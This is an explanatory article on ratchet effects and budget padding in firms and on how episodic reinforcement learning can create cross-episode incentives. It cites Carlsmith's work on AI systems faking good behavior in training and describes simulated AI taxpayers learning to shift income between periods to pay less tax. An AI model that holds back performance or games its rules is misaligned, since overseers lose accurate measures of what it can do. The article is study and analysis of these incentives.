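# Ratchet effects and cross-period budget gaming in episodic reinforcement learning

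## Ratcheted targets, padded budgets and training episodes

The ratchet effect is the output lost when people hold back today because a good result would make tomorrow's target harder. Economists have looked for it among pieceworkers, in centrally planned economies and in regulated monopolies. A classic account comes from Donald Roy, a sociology student who ran a radial drill in an American machine shop for eleven months near the end of the Second World War. He kept a diary about the men around him without telling them or the management.

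The shop paid by the piece, with a guaranteed minimum of 85 cents an hour. Soon after Roy arrived, a veteran operator named Jack Starkey told him that $1.25 an hour was the most anyone could turn in, even on a job where he could do better. Starkey, who was machining pump bodies, kept to that limit himself. He said that if he turned in $1.50 an hour that night, the Methods Department would retime the job the next day and halve the price, and he would be working for 85 cents an hour.

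In *Deux formes de freinage dans un atelier de mécanique*, the French translation of a 1952 article, Roy (2000) measured how much he held back on his own machine. He earned at least the pay floor in 669.4 hours of piecework. He made between 1.25 and 1.34 dollars an hour in 496.3 of those hours, and more than that in only 1.5. Roy had also tested how fast he could work. For the 20 jobs on which he could have exceeded the ceiling, he calculated that he had wasted 286 of 786.5 hours and that full effort would have paid an average of 2.01 dollars an hour.

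Suppose a machine-learning system took over Starkey's drill and received a reward for each night's output, while the Methods Department still retimed any job that paid too well. Whether the system would learn to stop at 1.25 dollars depends on details of its training that the everyday word "incentive" tends to obscure.

### The practice and the response

Ratcheting is the practice of setting the next period's target or budget partly from the current period's performance. The ratchet effect is a possible response to that practice. Aranda, Arellano and Davila (2013), in *Ratcheting Effect and the Role of Relative Target Setting*, keep the two apart in this way, and a simplified form of their equation describes the practice:

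$$B_{t+1} = B_t + \lambda\,(A_t - B_t)$$

Here *B* is the target, *A* is actual performance and λ is the ratchet rate, the share of this period's excess that goes into the next target. With a target of 100, an output of 120 and a ratchet rate of one half, the next target is 110. The full equation adds a constant for company-wide growth and allows a different rate for shortfalls. A manager can have good reason to ratchet, because past performance is evidence of what a branch or a worker can do. The rate should be high when an improvement looks permanent and low when it looks like luck.

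Whether the worker responds depends on the cross-period discount factor, β, which is the weight he gives to the next period's reward relative to this period's. By Starkey's own account, turning in 1.50 dollars would gain him 25 cents an hour tonight and cost him 40 cents an hour tomorrow. Counting tomorrow alone, he does better to hold back if β is above 0.625. If he has many more nights ahead of him, a much smaller β is enough. At a β of zero he has no reason to hold back, however severe the retiming. Office workers face the same tradeoff. In an example from SF Magazine's *Reversing the Ratchet Effect*, an accounting team that could close the month's books in ten hours has to consider that ten hours may become the standard for every month after.

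The men said they feared price cuts, and they kept to the quota, but Roy pointed out that this did not prove the fear was why they kept to it. An earlier school of researchers had blamed such quotas on workers' failure to understand management's economic logic. Roy wrote that settling the question would require changing the conditions so that workers no longer feared a cut, then seeing whether they still kept to the quota.

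Cardella and Depew (2016), in *Testing for the Ratchet Effect*, ran something close to that experiment. They paid participants by the piece for a real task over two work periods. In a baseline condition the rate stayed fixed, which gave an estimate of how much people could produce. In another, anyone who produced too much in the first period got a lower rate in the second, and participants cut their first-period output significantly. Holding back also made them less productive later, probably because they had practised less. When the second-period rate depended on the output of a whole group whose members could not talk to each other, participants almost stopped holding back, because each could produce freely and leave the restraint to the others. They held back again when the group could talk before starting.

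Field data on managers also suggest that targets can ratchet without a ratchet effect. Matějka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer (2024), in *The Ratchet Effect*, used nine annual surveys from 2011 to 2019 and found strong evidence that firms raise targets after good performance. They still rejected the ratchet effect, because managers who did well in one year tended to find the next year's target easier. A higher target doesn't penalize a manager whose prospects have improved by more than the target rose. The surveys measured perceived difficulty rather than output, but that is enough to show that a rising target is poor evidence that anyone is holding back.

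Budget padding, which accountants also call budgetary slack, means asking for or spending more than is needed so that present or future budgets stay generous. Ramlall and Grobbelaar (2024), in *Deficiencies in the traditional budgeting process cause the negative behaviour of budgetary slacking*, give two main motives for inflating a forecast. Managers want protection in case results disappoint, and they fear that meeting this year's budget will bring a harder one next year. Only the second motive links one period to the next. A manager about to retire could still pad for protection, so a padded request, like a low output, is not by itself evidence of concern for the future.

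### How training works, one episode at a time

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a system to make sequences of decisions. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes the standard set-up, in which an agent interacts with an environment. The agent's policy is the rule, today usually a neural network, that maps what it observes to an action. The environment responds with a new observation, and a number called the reward scores what happened. Training aims to find the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards.

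Designers usually divide the interaction into episodes, such as a game of chess, a conversation with a user or a night at the drill. When an episode ends, the environment normally resets to a starting state. The return is the sum of rewards from a given step to the end of the episode. Many systems discount it, multiplying each later reward by a further factor of γ, a number between zero and one. *Topological Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) justifies discounting on the grounds that it keeps the sum finite when the interaction never ends and fits the common preference for getting rewards sooner. γ applies between steps within an episode, while β, which is easily confused with it, concerns what happens after the episode ends. A learner can have a γ of one and a β of zero.

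Policy-gradient methods are the simplest place to see what training does with the return. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) sets out the basic procedure, known as REINFORCE: run the current policy for a batch of complete episodes, record every state, action and reward, adjust the policy, throw the batch away and collect a new one. The adjustment follows this formula, here in nearly the notation of *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026):

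$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,(G_t - b(s_t))\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\,\big]$$

Here, θ is the set of adjustable numbers in the policy network, and *J* is the expected return that training is meant to raise. The right-hand factor is the direction to move θ to make action *a* more likely in state *s*, and the bracket in front of it sets how far to move. The bracket is the return that followed the action, *G*, minus a baseline *b*, which is roughly the return expected from that state. An action that did better than expected therefore becomes more likely. When the bracket is negative, the update reverses direction and makes the action less likely, which *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains for the version without a baseline.

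Whether training can reward holding back depends on where *G* stops. In episodic training, it stops at the last step of the episode. If high output tonight brings in the Methods Department tomorrow, the reward lost tomorrow doesn't count toward the score for tonight's actions.

But the reset does not always erase everything. Carry-over state is anything that survives the reset and affects later reward, such as a target, a file, a memory, or a human rater's standards. Roy's shop had two kinds: the price of each job, which lasted until someone changed it, and the finished pieces that operators kept back to turn in on another day. Carry-over state can create a cross-episode incentive, where an agent can gain reward in later episodes by giving up reward in the current one.

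### The episode that designers name and the one that training enforces

A cross-episode incentive can exist even if nothing in training pushes a model towards it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023) separates these issues in *Two concepts of an "episode"*, part of a longer report on whether AI systems might fake good behavior during training. He calls the natural-seeming unit that designers choose the intuitive episode. The incentivized episode is the time span over which training directly pushes a model to care about the consequences of its actions.

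The length of the incentivized episode depends on which consequences the training updates respond to. If training runs from January 1 to July 1, the episode can last at most six months, because no update could reflect anything later, and it may be much shorter. It may also be longer than the unit the designers had in mind. For example, a language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, but training on the standard transformer architecture also favors computation at one token that helps to predict later ones, so the episode is longer than a single token.

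Carlsmith illustrates the distinction with an agent that can, each day, either take 1 point of reward for itself or give 10 points to the next day's agent. The designers treat each day as an episode. Over a month, an agent that always gives ends up with nearly ten times as much as one that always takes. The giver is like the machine-shop operator who forgoes pay tonight to keep tomorrow's price good. If training pushes the agent to give, the day is not the incentivized episode.

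Plain policy gradients train the agent to take. On the first day, taking yields 1 and giving yields 0, so the update favors taking. On the second day, the agent chooses between 11 for taking and 10 for giving if its predecessor gave, or between 1 and 0 if its predecessor took. Taking yields one point more in both cases, and the update doesn't credit the earlier giving that produced the better day. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, found this behavior in simple agents, though they also found training set-ups that reverse it.

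Carlsmith was not fully satisfied with the explanation. If the agent cannot tell whether its predecessor gave, and the update depends on how far the reward exceeds expectation, then a good day beats expectation whatever the agent does. Might training then reinforce the habits that lead to good days?

The formula resolves most of this worry. If good and bad days are equally likely and the agent gives half the time, the baseline is 5.5. Giving yields 10 on a good day (4.5 above the baseline) and 0 on a bad one (5.5 below), so it averages half a point below the baseline. Taking yields 11 or 1, which averages half a point above. A lucky run of good days can push a learner towards giving for a while, but the average push is towards taking. The calculation assumes that today's choice is independent of yesterday's. This is true when a fixed policy draws each day's choice separately, but not when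 some process compares habitual givers with habitual takers over many days, in which case giving can win.

A short incentivized episode does not guarantee a short-sighted model either. Carlsmith imagines training a model to collect as many gold coins as possible in ten minutes. The model might acquire the goal of collecting coins over all time, since pursuing either goal can earn the same reward during those ten minutes. Or a company might reward a model today for decisions that look good for its long-term profit. If the company judges well, the highest-scoring model could be one that aims at long-term profit, even though every update happens before the profit arrives.

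Cases like these led a commenter on Carlsmith's LessWrong post to call the whole concept confused. The commenter argued that the definition requires a span of time beyond which training is known not to push the model to care, and that no such span exists. By definition, only consequences that arrive after training has ended are known not to influence it. The commenter prefers the term "incentivizing episode". Events inside the episode cause the updates, but what those updates encourage is an open question and may include concern for what comes later. For instance, designers could inspect a network's internal activity and reward patterns that indicate such concern, and it would be odd to say that this training exerts no direct pressure towards long-term goals. The commenter cares about how reliably concern for the future accompanies high reward in the episode, and thinks that whether the link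 counts as "direct" mostly depends on what people find obvious.

The commenter has a point, and Carlsmith concedes part of it by agreeing that it is natural to speak of direct pressure where a longer-term goal earns more reward. Even if the updates never depend on later reward, it doesn't follow that training does not encourage caring about later reward. One can check what affects the updates by reading the training code, but finding out what sort of model they produce takes experiments on the model. The commenter allowed that the practical difference might be slight if it only makes beyond-episode goals rare rather than excluded by definition. For the drill, setting β to zero in the update rule removes one cause of holding back, but the finished system still has to be tested.

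### Present, revealed and pursued

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike offer a vocabulary that avoids much of this trouble by separating the situation, the learner and the behavior. An incentive for a behavior is present if the behavior would increase performance. It is revealed to a learner if that learner, given enough capacity and training, would learn to perform the behavior more often than chance, and hidden otherwise. It is pursued if the learner actually performs the behavior.

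Their example is a news recommendation system that scores well when it predicts what users will click. Some kinds of user are easier to predict than others, so the system has an incentive to drive the difficult ones away. That incentive stays hidden when the learning algorithm ignores its effect on who visits the site. Adding an outer loop, a second selection process that compares learners over longer spans than their own training updates cover, may reveal it. Even then, the system may never act on the incentive, perhaps because it is too hard to work out which articles drive people away.

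Krueger and colleagues call the change in the audience an auto-induced distributional shift, meaning a change in a learner's future inputs caused by the learner's own behavior. A ratcheted target fits this description because the learner's target in each episode depends on what it did in the previous one.

The vocabulary also helps us avoid reading too much into what a system does. A learner that does not hold back may simply have had too little training to discover that holding back increases its reward, and a later change to the algorithm could lead it to start. It is just as easy to mistake accidental behavior for a response to an incentive. Krueger and colleagues note that hiding an incentive is different from forbidding the behavior, which can still occur by accident. Roy's caution about his workmates therefore also applies to a system that stops at 1.25 dollars, which may be protecting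 tomorrow's price or may just be bad at drilling.

A learner will hold back because of later targets only if three conditions hold together. The first is a rule that ties later targets or budgets to present performance, with a penalty large enough to outweigh what the learner gives up now. The Methods Department supplied such a rule. The second is carry-over state, because the rule can't give the learner a reason to hold back if its effects vanish at the reset. Starkey would have had no reason to hold back if the shop had restored the old prices every morning.

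The third is a process that responds to later reward. Starkey could plan, working out tonight what would happen tomorrow. An artificial agent might plan in the same way if it can learn how its targets are set. Training can also respond to later reward, without any planning, if the updates count reward from more than one episode. So can selection, if an outer loop keeps the learners with the best long-run totals. A plain policy-gradient learner at Starkey's drill, trained one night at a time, would have the rule and the carry-over state but no such process. Training would push it to turn in $1.50 an hour on the first night and, after the price cut, as much as it could at the new rate.

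## Factories and offices where this year's result sets next year's target

Starkey compared one good night with one bad one, but a raised target usually lasts longer than a night. Each new target starts from the one before, so a single good month can leave a worker worse off in every month that follows. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, modeled how an enterprise should respond when it takes these later effects into account. He considered this way of setting targets almost universal in economic planning. According to *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined*, Soviet planners raised a factory's target for subsequent years whenever it met or exceeded its plan.

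### What one more unit is worth

Suppose a worker earns a bonus of 1 for every unit of output above target and loses 1 for every unit below it. The target moves each period by λ times the gap between output and target, as in the rule given earlier, which can also be written like this:

$$B_{t+1} = (1-\lambda)\,B_t + \lambda A_t$$

The new target keeps a share 1−λ of the old one, so a rise in the target fades gradually.

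Now let the worker make one extra unit today and change nothing afterwards. Today's bonus goes up by 1. Next period's target is higher by λ, so next period's bonus is lower by λ. In the period after that, a share 1−λ of the rise is still in the target, and the worker loses λ(1−λ). The loss after that is λ(1−λ)², and so on. To value these losses today, the worker multiplies each by β once for every period of delay:

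$$\text{loss} = \beta\lambda + \beta^2\lambda(1-\lambda) + \beta^3\lambda(1-\lambda)^2 + \dots = \frac{\beta\lambda}{1-\beta(1-\lambda)}$$

The sum is this simple because each term is β(1−λ) times the one before it. Subtracting the loss from today's bonus of 1 gives the true value of the extra unit:

$$1 - \frac{\beta\lambda}{1-\beta(1-\lambda)} = \frac{1-\beta}{1-\beta(1-\lambda)}$$

When β is zero, the fraction equals 1, and the worker values the bonus in full however fast the target moves. As β approaches 1, the fraction falls to zero for any positive λ. Without discounting, the later losses add up to exactly 1, so a perfectly patient worker gains nothing from the extra unit.

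A gentle ratchet therefore takes back as much as a harsh one, but more slowly. At a β of 0.9, an extra unit is worth 53 percent of its face value if λ is 0.1, 18 percent if λ is 0.5, and 10 percent if λ is 1. Weitzman's model also includes random shocks, but with a bonus this simple, they change the worker's pay without changing the value of an extra unit.

### A worker who can make ten units or six

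In this example, a worker chooses high or low effort each period. High effort yields 10 units but causes fatigue and trouble equivalent to losing 3 in pay. Low effort yields 6 units and causes none. Pay is 1 per unit above target, and λ is 0.5.

High effort adds 4 units. With a fixed target those units earn 4 for a cost of 3, so the worker should always choose it. With the ratchet, high effort pays only if 4 times the fraction above is greater than 3:

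$$4 \times \frac{1-\beta}{1-0.5\beta} > 3 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad 1-\beta > 0.75 - 0.375\beta \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \beta < 0.4$$

The table follows a worker who starts with a target of 6, works hard once and then returns to low effort.

| Period | Target | Output | Bonus | Cost of effort | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 10 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 8 | 6 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| 3 | 7 | 6 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
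| 4 | 6.5 | 6 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

The losses from the second period onwards add up to 4 if the worker doesn't discount them. At a β of 0.4 they are worth exactly 1 today, which cancels the first period's gain.

A patient worker does worse by working hard every period than by never making more than 6. With hard work, the target climbs towards 10 and the bonus shrinks towards zero, while the effort still takes 3 off the worker's payoff each period. A worker who never makes more than 6 keeps a target of 6 and ends each period at zero. If a unit is worth 1 to the firm, high effort would add 4 in output and subtract 3 in effort, so each period of holding back wastes 1.

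All this assumes that the worker knows how the target moves and does the sum, or at least acts as if he had.

### Learning to hold back

Shop-floor accounts suggest that workers usually learned from experience that high output led to rate cuts. The industrial sociologist Stanley Mathewson collected such accounts in the 1930s, and *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2010) quotes some of them. In one department of a tire plant, pieceworkers pushed their earnings up to $12 a day and management immediately cut the rate. An employee there said that the work now paid at most $7 a day, and that the men could do much more but were careful not to. Another informant, a woman who had held many kinds of job, said that she had learned through "sad experience" never to work at anything like full capacity. As in Roy's shop, nobody tested these explanations by changing the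 rules.

In a laboratory, the experimenter can remove the later period. Charness and colleagues recruited 159 people in France to play the owners of a campus food stand and the workers who rented it from them. A talented worker earned 35 points in the first stage for producing a lot and 22.5 for producing little. The owner saw the output and then set the rent for a second stage that lasted twice as long, in which a talented worker could earn 70 points at the low rent but only 34 at the high one. Over both stages, a talented worker earned 69 points by producing a lot and then paying the high rent, and 92.5 by producing little and then paying the low rent. A computer played the less talented workers, who made up two-thirds of the workforce, so a talented worker who produced little could pass for one of them.

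In the practice rounds, which had no second stage, talented workers chose low output about 4 percent of the time. When there was a second stage, they chose it 61 percent of the time. Owners charged the high rent after 92 percent of high outputs and 12 percent of low ones, so by choosing low output a talented worker gave up 12.5 points to gain about 29 on average.

Four of the 14 talented workers never learned to hold back and produced at full capacity in every round. Most of the others took a few rounds to learn, and nearly all of the learning happened in the first ten of the 20 rounds. Charness and colleagues also describe a 1998 experiment by Chaudhuri in which most workers revealed their ability at once and many employers failed to take advantage. They suspect that the game was too complicated and abstract for people to learn.

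Cooper, Kagel and colleagues (1999), in *Gaming against Managers in Incentive Systems*, tested whether people with real experience do better by running a game about planners and factories with Chinese students and with Chinese managers who had dealt with planners in their jobs. Theory predicts that managers of productive factories will imitate managers of unproductive ones, so that the planner cannot tell them apart. Both groups learned to do this only gradually, and neither did it as fully as the theory predicts. Multiplying the stakes by five made more people play strategically from the start. Describing the game in terms of planners and factories helped the managers but had little effect on the students.

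Charness and colleagues also found that competition nearly eliminated the effect. When each worker could choose between two owners in the second stage, talented workers held back in none of 180 cases, because an owner who raised the rent would probably lose the worker to the other owner. When two workers competed for one owner, they held back in only 12 percent of cases. Owners did raise the rent in this setting, but a worker who hid his talent might not be rehired to benefit from a low rent. In the model, β reflects both the worker's patience and the chance that he will still be employed.

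### Two firms, two answers

*Incentive Complexity, Bounded Rationality and Effort Provision* (Abeler, Huffman and Raymond, 2023) reports the best field experiment on the question, which found almost no ratchet effect. In the experiment, a company paid warehouse workers who picked products for online orders a bonus based on their speed relative to a target. The researchers randomly assigned all 1,294 people hired over 40 weeks to one of two groups. Both groups had the same fixed targets in their fourth to sixth weeks, but one group knew that each worker's target for the next three weeks would be halfway between the warehouse average and that worker's own speed in weeks four to six. The weight on a worker's own output was one half, as in the example above, but the higher target lasted only three weeks.

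A worker who saw the connection should have slowed down. Abeler and colleagues used the workers' response to ordinary bonuses to estimate that fully rational workers would cut effort by at least 5.5 percent. The actual cut was 0.1 percent, with a confidence interval from a cut of 1.2 percent to a rise of 1.0 percent. These workers did care about money, since the original bonus with fixed rates had raised effort by about 12.5 percent. In a second trial, 1,447 workers had rates that depended on a group's output. That trial ran for ten months, which gave people much longer to learn, and the cut was 1.0 percent.

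The researchers then gave warehouse workers an online task to find out what they had missed. When the pay scheme copied the one in the warehouse, only 19 percent mentioned the effect on later pay when they described the best way to work. In a simplified version 44 percent did, and their effort came very close to the rational level. The simplified version stated the later loss in money instead of leaving workers to infer it from a target rate, made the loss independent of how hard they would work later, and removed random variation. In a further experiment with online workers from another platform, adding back any of these complications made people behave more as if there were no ratchet. Warehouse workers who noticed the effect on later pay in the online task had also responded more strongly in the warehouse.

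The company benefited. Its workers put in more effort than was good for them, and the version published in 2025 reports that this improved efficiency. But relying on a scheme being hard to understand is risky, because someone may explain it to the workers.

For *Incentives and Ratcheting in a Multiproduct Firm*, Brahm and Poblete helped CCU, Chile's largest drinks company, change the monthly goals of 53 salespeople, raising the goal by 15 percent for either wine or spirits and lowering it by 15 percent for the other. Pay depended on sales as a fraction of the goal, so each bottle added more to pay in the category with the lower goal. Salespeople whose supervisors had no history of ratcheting sold relatively more in that category. Those whose supervisors ratcheted hard followed the new goals and sold relatively more in the other category, since beating an easy goal would have led to a harder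 one later. The two reactions cancelled out, so the average alone would have shown no response to incentives. Salespeople in their first year behaved as if they were unaware of the ratchet, and those who had been there longer allowed for it more.

Bojilov, Brahm and Poblete (2025), in *Measuring the Output Reduction due to Incentive Ratcheting in the Field*, estimate the sales lost to ratcheting. Until August 2016, about half of the company's sales units let supervisors set goals as they liked. When sales exceeded a goal, some supervisors raised the next one by almost the full excess, while others barely changed it. The company then moved everyone to a public formula that set the new goal as the sum of 25 percent of last month's sales, 15 percent of the month before, 10 percent of the month before that, and 50 percent of sales in the same month a year earlier. This weakened the ratchet for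 salespeople whose supervisors had raised goals sharply, but those whose supervisors had barely raised them might find the formula tougher.

After the switch, sales rose about 19 percent more for a salesperson whose supervisor had ratcheted one standard deviation harder than another's. The researchers estimate that removing the supervisors' ratcheting would raise sales by 34 to 39 percent, but they treat this as an upper limit because achieving it would require the company to promise never to use past sales to set goals. Sales fell twice as much when ratcheting went from none to some as when it went from average to high.

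Bojilov and colleagues explain the loss with a simpler version of Weitzman's model, in which this period's sales affect only the next goal. An extra unit is then worth 1−βλ. For the worker who can make ten units or six, the threshold for holding back would be a β of 0.5 rather than 0.4, and even a perfectly patient worker would keep half the value of an extra unit. The company's actual formula is harsher in this respect because its four weights add up to one. An extra unit sold therefore raises goals by a total of one unit over the following year, though half of that increase comes only in the twelfth month.

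Sales also slowed within the month as people approached their goal. Daily sales were 12 percent lower when a salesperson had reached between 90 and 100 percent of the goal than when he was below 80 percent, and 27 percent lower once he had passed 120 percent. The 27 percent drop is weaker evidence of a ratchet effect, because commissions stopped rising at 125 percent of the goal and salespeople past 120 percent had little more to earn. But a union document from 2017 described the goals as a brake on sales and quoted a salesperson who said he just met them.

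To explain why Chilean salespeople saw what warehouse workers missed, Bojilov and colleagues point out that the salespeople had years to learn, that the change was permanent and written into their labor contracts, and that the company faced little competition for its staff. Time cannot be the whole explanation, because ten months made little difference in the warehouse. Meeting their supervisor every morning to go over their figures may also have helped the salespeople, whereas each warehouse worker's pay combined rates from as many as 75 areas.

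Workers respond faster when told about the ratchet outright. Bojilov and colleagues describe experiments by Bellemare and Shearer in which tree planters cut their effort by around 20 percent when told in advance that their piece rate would depend on their performance over the first few days.

The evidence on managers goes the other way. Matějka and colleagues, whose surveys showed targets rising after good years without becoming harder to meet, also built a model showing that earlier researchers' statistical tests can find a ratchet effect when none exists. Their own test measures whether the next target feels more difficult after a good year, so it would not detect a manager who holds back enough to keep targets from ever becoming difficult. The Chilean estimates don't have this weakness because they are based on sales, but they come from one company and from jobs in which individual output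 is easy to count.

### Budgets that shrink when nobody spends them

The rule for a sales target also applies to a spending budget. If a department leaves one unit unspent, its next budget falls by λ, the one after that by λ(1−λ), and so on. With λ at 0.5 and β at 0.9, saving that unit costs the department 0.82 units of later budget.

Wasting a budget takes less foresight than holding back output. The worker in the example gives up a net gain of 1 today by holding back, which is worthwhile only if β is above 0.4. A manager whose savings go back to headquarters gives up nothing by spending them, so any β above zero is enough. *Target ratcheting* (2015) notes that a unit with both kinds of target may earn less than it could and spend more than it needs.

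Padding a request, which is common, is different from spending what is left. In a 1973 survey by Onsi, cited in Schatzberg and Stevens's *Public and Private Forms of Opportunism within the Organization* (2008), 80 percent of middle managers admitted bargaining for slack. But most laboratory work on padding, including Schatzberg and Stevens's own experiment, is about gains within a single period.

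In one experiment, 96 MBA students worked in pairs of a producer and a manager. The producer proposed a production budget, which the manager could see, and secretly chose high or low effort. Output was either 4 or 10 units, and high effort raised the chance of 10 from one in three to two in three. The producer earned a bonus of 5 cents for each unit above the budget, so proposing a budget of zero was most profitable. High effort added two units on average, worth 10 cents, but cost the producer an extra 15 cents. A selfish producer would therefore propose zero and choose low effort, even without considering the next round.

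Producers padded their budgets more as they gained experience, partly because they had taken turns as managers and seen others do it. When managers had the power to reject a budget, padding fell by about half. Managers who tolerated more padding got more effort in return, especially if the pairs stayed together, and the managers' expected pay rose at no cost to the producers. Some slack can evidently create goodwill, so a firm that removes all of it may lose effort that it can't observe.

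A later period can also discourage padding. In a 2026 laboratory experiment, a firm could threaten to move managers to a less favorable contract if profits fell too low, and the threat reduced slack significantly. An appeal to social norms had no comparable effect, alone or combined with the threat. The threat worsened the next period's terms after a poor result, whereas a ratchet worsens them after a good one, so the way concern for the future changes behavior depends on which result the rule penalizes.

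The best-known evidence on using up a budget comes from the US federal government. Liebman and Mahoney (2017), in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, found that agencies spent 4.9 times as much on procurement in the last week of the fiscal year as in an average week during the rest of it. According to the American Economic Association's *Use it or lose it* (2017), that week accounted for 8.7 percent of the year's spending; an even pace would put it at about 2 percent. Liebman and Mahoney's 2013 working paper reports that year-end information technology projects were also 2.2 to 5.6 times more likely to get a quality rating below the middle of the scale.

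Agencies might rush to spend because unspent money expires, or because they want to protect next year's appropriation, which is the common explanation. Spending figures alone can't distinguish these motives, since even an official who never thought about next year's budget would prefer a mediocre computer system to none. One federal agency was allowed to carry unspent technology funds into the next year, and it showed neither a spike in spending nor a drop in quality. If the main worry had been a smaller appropriation, that agency should have rushed too. This is only one agency, but its record suggests that expiry matters more than the ratchet in this case. Liebman and Mahoney calculate that letting agencies roll money over could produce welfare gains of up to 13 percent.

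### Promises, peers and transfers

The firm can remove the ratchet effect by no longer basing next year's target on this year's output. With λ at zero, an extra unit keeps its full value at every β, and the worker in the example makes ten units. But this works only if the worker believes the firm will leave the target alone. Once the firm has seen a worker make ten units against a target of six, it can save money by raising the target, and the worker knows this in advance.

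Economists debated for much of the 1980s whether a firm could avoid the ratchet effect without making a long-term commitment. As *The Curse of Long Horizons* (2020) recounts, Lazear argued in 1986 that strong enough incentives would overcome the effect at no loss of efficiency if workers don't mind risk. In the example, a worker with a β of 0.9 would choose high effort if the bonus were more than about 4.1 per unit instead of 1. Gibbons replied the next year that Lazear had implicitly assumed a long-term commitment, and that without one the firm could not get efficient effort from its more productive workers. Laffont and Tirole then proved more generally that a firm unable to commit cannot get workers of every type to reveal what they can do. Survey evidence from Matějka and colleagues fits this view, since targets eased most after a good year in firms where long-term promises were more credible.

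Promising not to change rates also has a drawback. The warehouse company wanted flexible rates because its machinery, software and mix of products kept changing, and a rate that was fair one year could be far too easy or too hard the next. A public formula like the Chilean one is a compromise. It stops a supervisor from punishing workers for a good month on a whim, but a good month still raises the goal.

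Another remedy is to use the results of comparable units when setting a target. IESE's *The Tao of target setting* (2015) summarizes a study by Aranda and colleagues of 376 travel agency branches over five years. The branches sold the same products and were similar in size, so a supervisor could compare them to judge whether one branch's good year reflected a lasting improvement or an exceptional effort. Targets that took account of comparable branches worked better than targets based on a branch's own history.

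Suppose ten workers like the one in the example share a target that follows their average output. One worker's extra unit raises the average by only a tenth of a unit, so that worker's later loss is a tenth of what it was. High effort is then worthwhile at any β. However, if the ten agree to hold back together, as Cardella and Depew's groups did once they could talk, each faces the full loss again. Peer targets also don't work for a firm with only one factory of its kind, or with branches in very different towns, because it has nothing suitable to compare.

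A firm can also move workers between jobs. Ickes and Samuelson (1987), in *Job Transfers and Incentives in Complex Organizations*, asked why Soviet enterprises and the US military regularly did this, even though it wasted skills that were useful only in the old job. They showed that transfers can be worth this loss because a person about to leave a job can reveal how productive it is without facing the higher target, which will fall on the next person to hold it. Krueger and colleagues' context swapping, which moves learning algorithms between environments, similarly separates each learner from the later consequences of its actions.

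Transfers have to be frequent to work by themselves. If the worker has a fixed chance of being moved each period, later losses matter to him only while he stays, so β in the formula is multiplied by the chance of staying. With a β of 0.9, that chance must be below 44 percent before high effort is worthwhile for him. Few firms could replace more than half of their machinists every period and still have people who knew the machines. A firm could transfer workers less often if it also slowed the ratchet, but its targets would then take longer to catch up.

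Ickes and Samuelson assume that the firm doesn't know how productive the job is. If a good result instead shows that the worker is unusually able, the firm can set a higher target for that worker in the next job as well, however often it transfers workers. A fast operator who moved from pump bodies to another machine would leave the old price behind, but the firm would still know he was fast.

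## Simulated taxpayers that shift income between tax periods

An artificial learner can learn through ordinary training that one period's result affects the next period's target, if its designers put several accounting periods inside one episode. Many people in factories and offices never noticed this link. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020), a paper by researchers at the software company Salesforce, describes a small simulated economy with several tax periods in each episode. The taxpayers and the government both learned by reinforcement, and the taxpayers learned to move income from one tax period to another.

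### Four workers and a planner

The economy is a 25-by-25 grid with four agents. They gather wood and stone, trade, and turn one unit of each material into a house, which earns them coins. A house earns the least skilled agent 11.3 coins and the most skilled 22.2. In a typical run without taxes, the two least skilled agents gave up building and sold materials to the most skilled one, who did little except build.

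Each 1,000-step episode contains ten tax periods of 100 steps. At the start of each period, a separate neural network, the planner, sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets. All four agents face the same rates. When the period ends, each agent pays tax on what it earned in that period, and the simulation shares the revenue equally among them. The planner's reward is the change in social welfare, which Zheng and colleagues defined as income equality multiplied by total income.

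Each agent's utility rises with its coins and falls with its labor:

$$u = \frac{C^{\,1-\eta}-1}{1-\eta} - L$$

*C* is the number of coins the agent holds and *L* is all the labor it has done so far. The constant η, set at 0.23, makes each further coin worth a little less than the one before. Moving one square takes 0.21 units of labor and building a house takes 2.1. The reward at each step is the change in utility, and the agents learn to maximize the discounted sum of these rewards over the whole episode.

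The discount factor γ is 0.998 per step, which compounds to about 0.82 over a tax period. Because the tax periods fall within the episode, γ discounts later periods as β did for the factory worker.

The agents can see the current tax rates and how much of the period has passed. Their policy network also has a recurrent part that carries memory from step to step until the episode ends. Training updated the network every 200 steps, before the episode was over, using a learned estimate of the reward from the remaining tax periods.

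### Why an uneven income pays less tax

After training, agents alternated between high and low incomes. In the episode that Zheng and colleagues plot, the most skilled agent's income varied widely between periods, and it paid less tax than it would have paid by earning its average income in every period. Agents behaved this way under both the planner's schedule and one based on economist Emmanuel Saez's formula for optimal taxes. Both schedules had lower rates on some high incomes than on incomes below them.

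Suppose the tax is 40 percent on the first 50 coins earned in a period and 10 percent on anything above that. An agent that earns 50 coins in each of two periods pays 20 each time, or 40 in total. An agent that earns 100 in one period and nothing in the other pays 20 on the first 50 coins and 5 on the rest, or 25 in total. Earning everything in one period therefore saves 15 coins. If four agents share the tax revenue equally, the agent's own share falls by 3.75 coins, so its net gain is 11.25.

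When marginal tax rates rise with income, an agent instead pays less tax by earning evenly across periods. Under the 2018 US federal schedule, scaled in the simulation so that one coin stood for $1,000, earning 50 coins twice incurs 13.7 coins in tax, while earning 100 and then nothing incurs 18.2. In a second paper titled *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) looked for income shifting under this schedule and did not find it.

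In that second paper, the planner's tax rates were highest on income between 39 and 160 coins and low between 160 and 510, so an agent could gain by shifting some of its income into the low-rate range in a few good years. At least 64 percent more incomes fell between 204 and 510 coins than under the other tax systems, and 92 percent fewer fell above 510, where the rate rose again.

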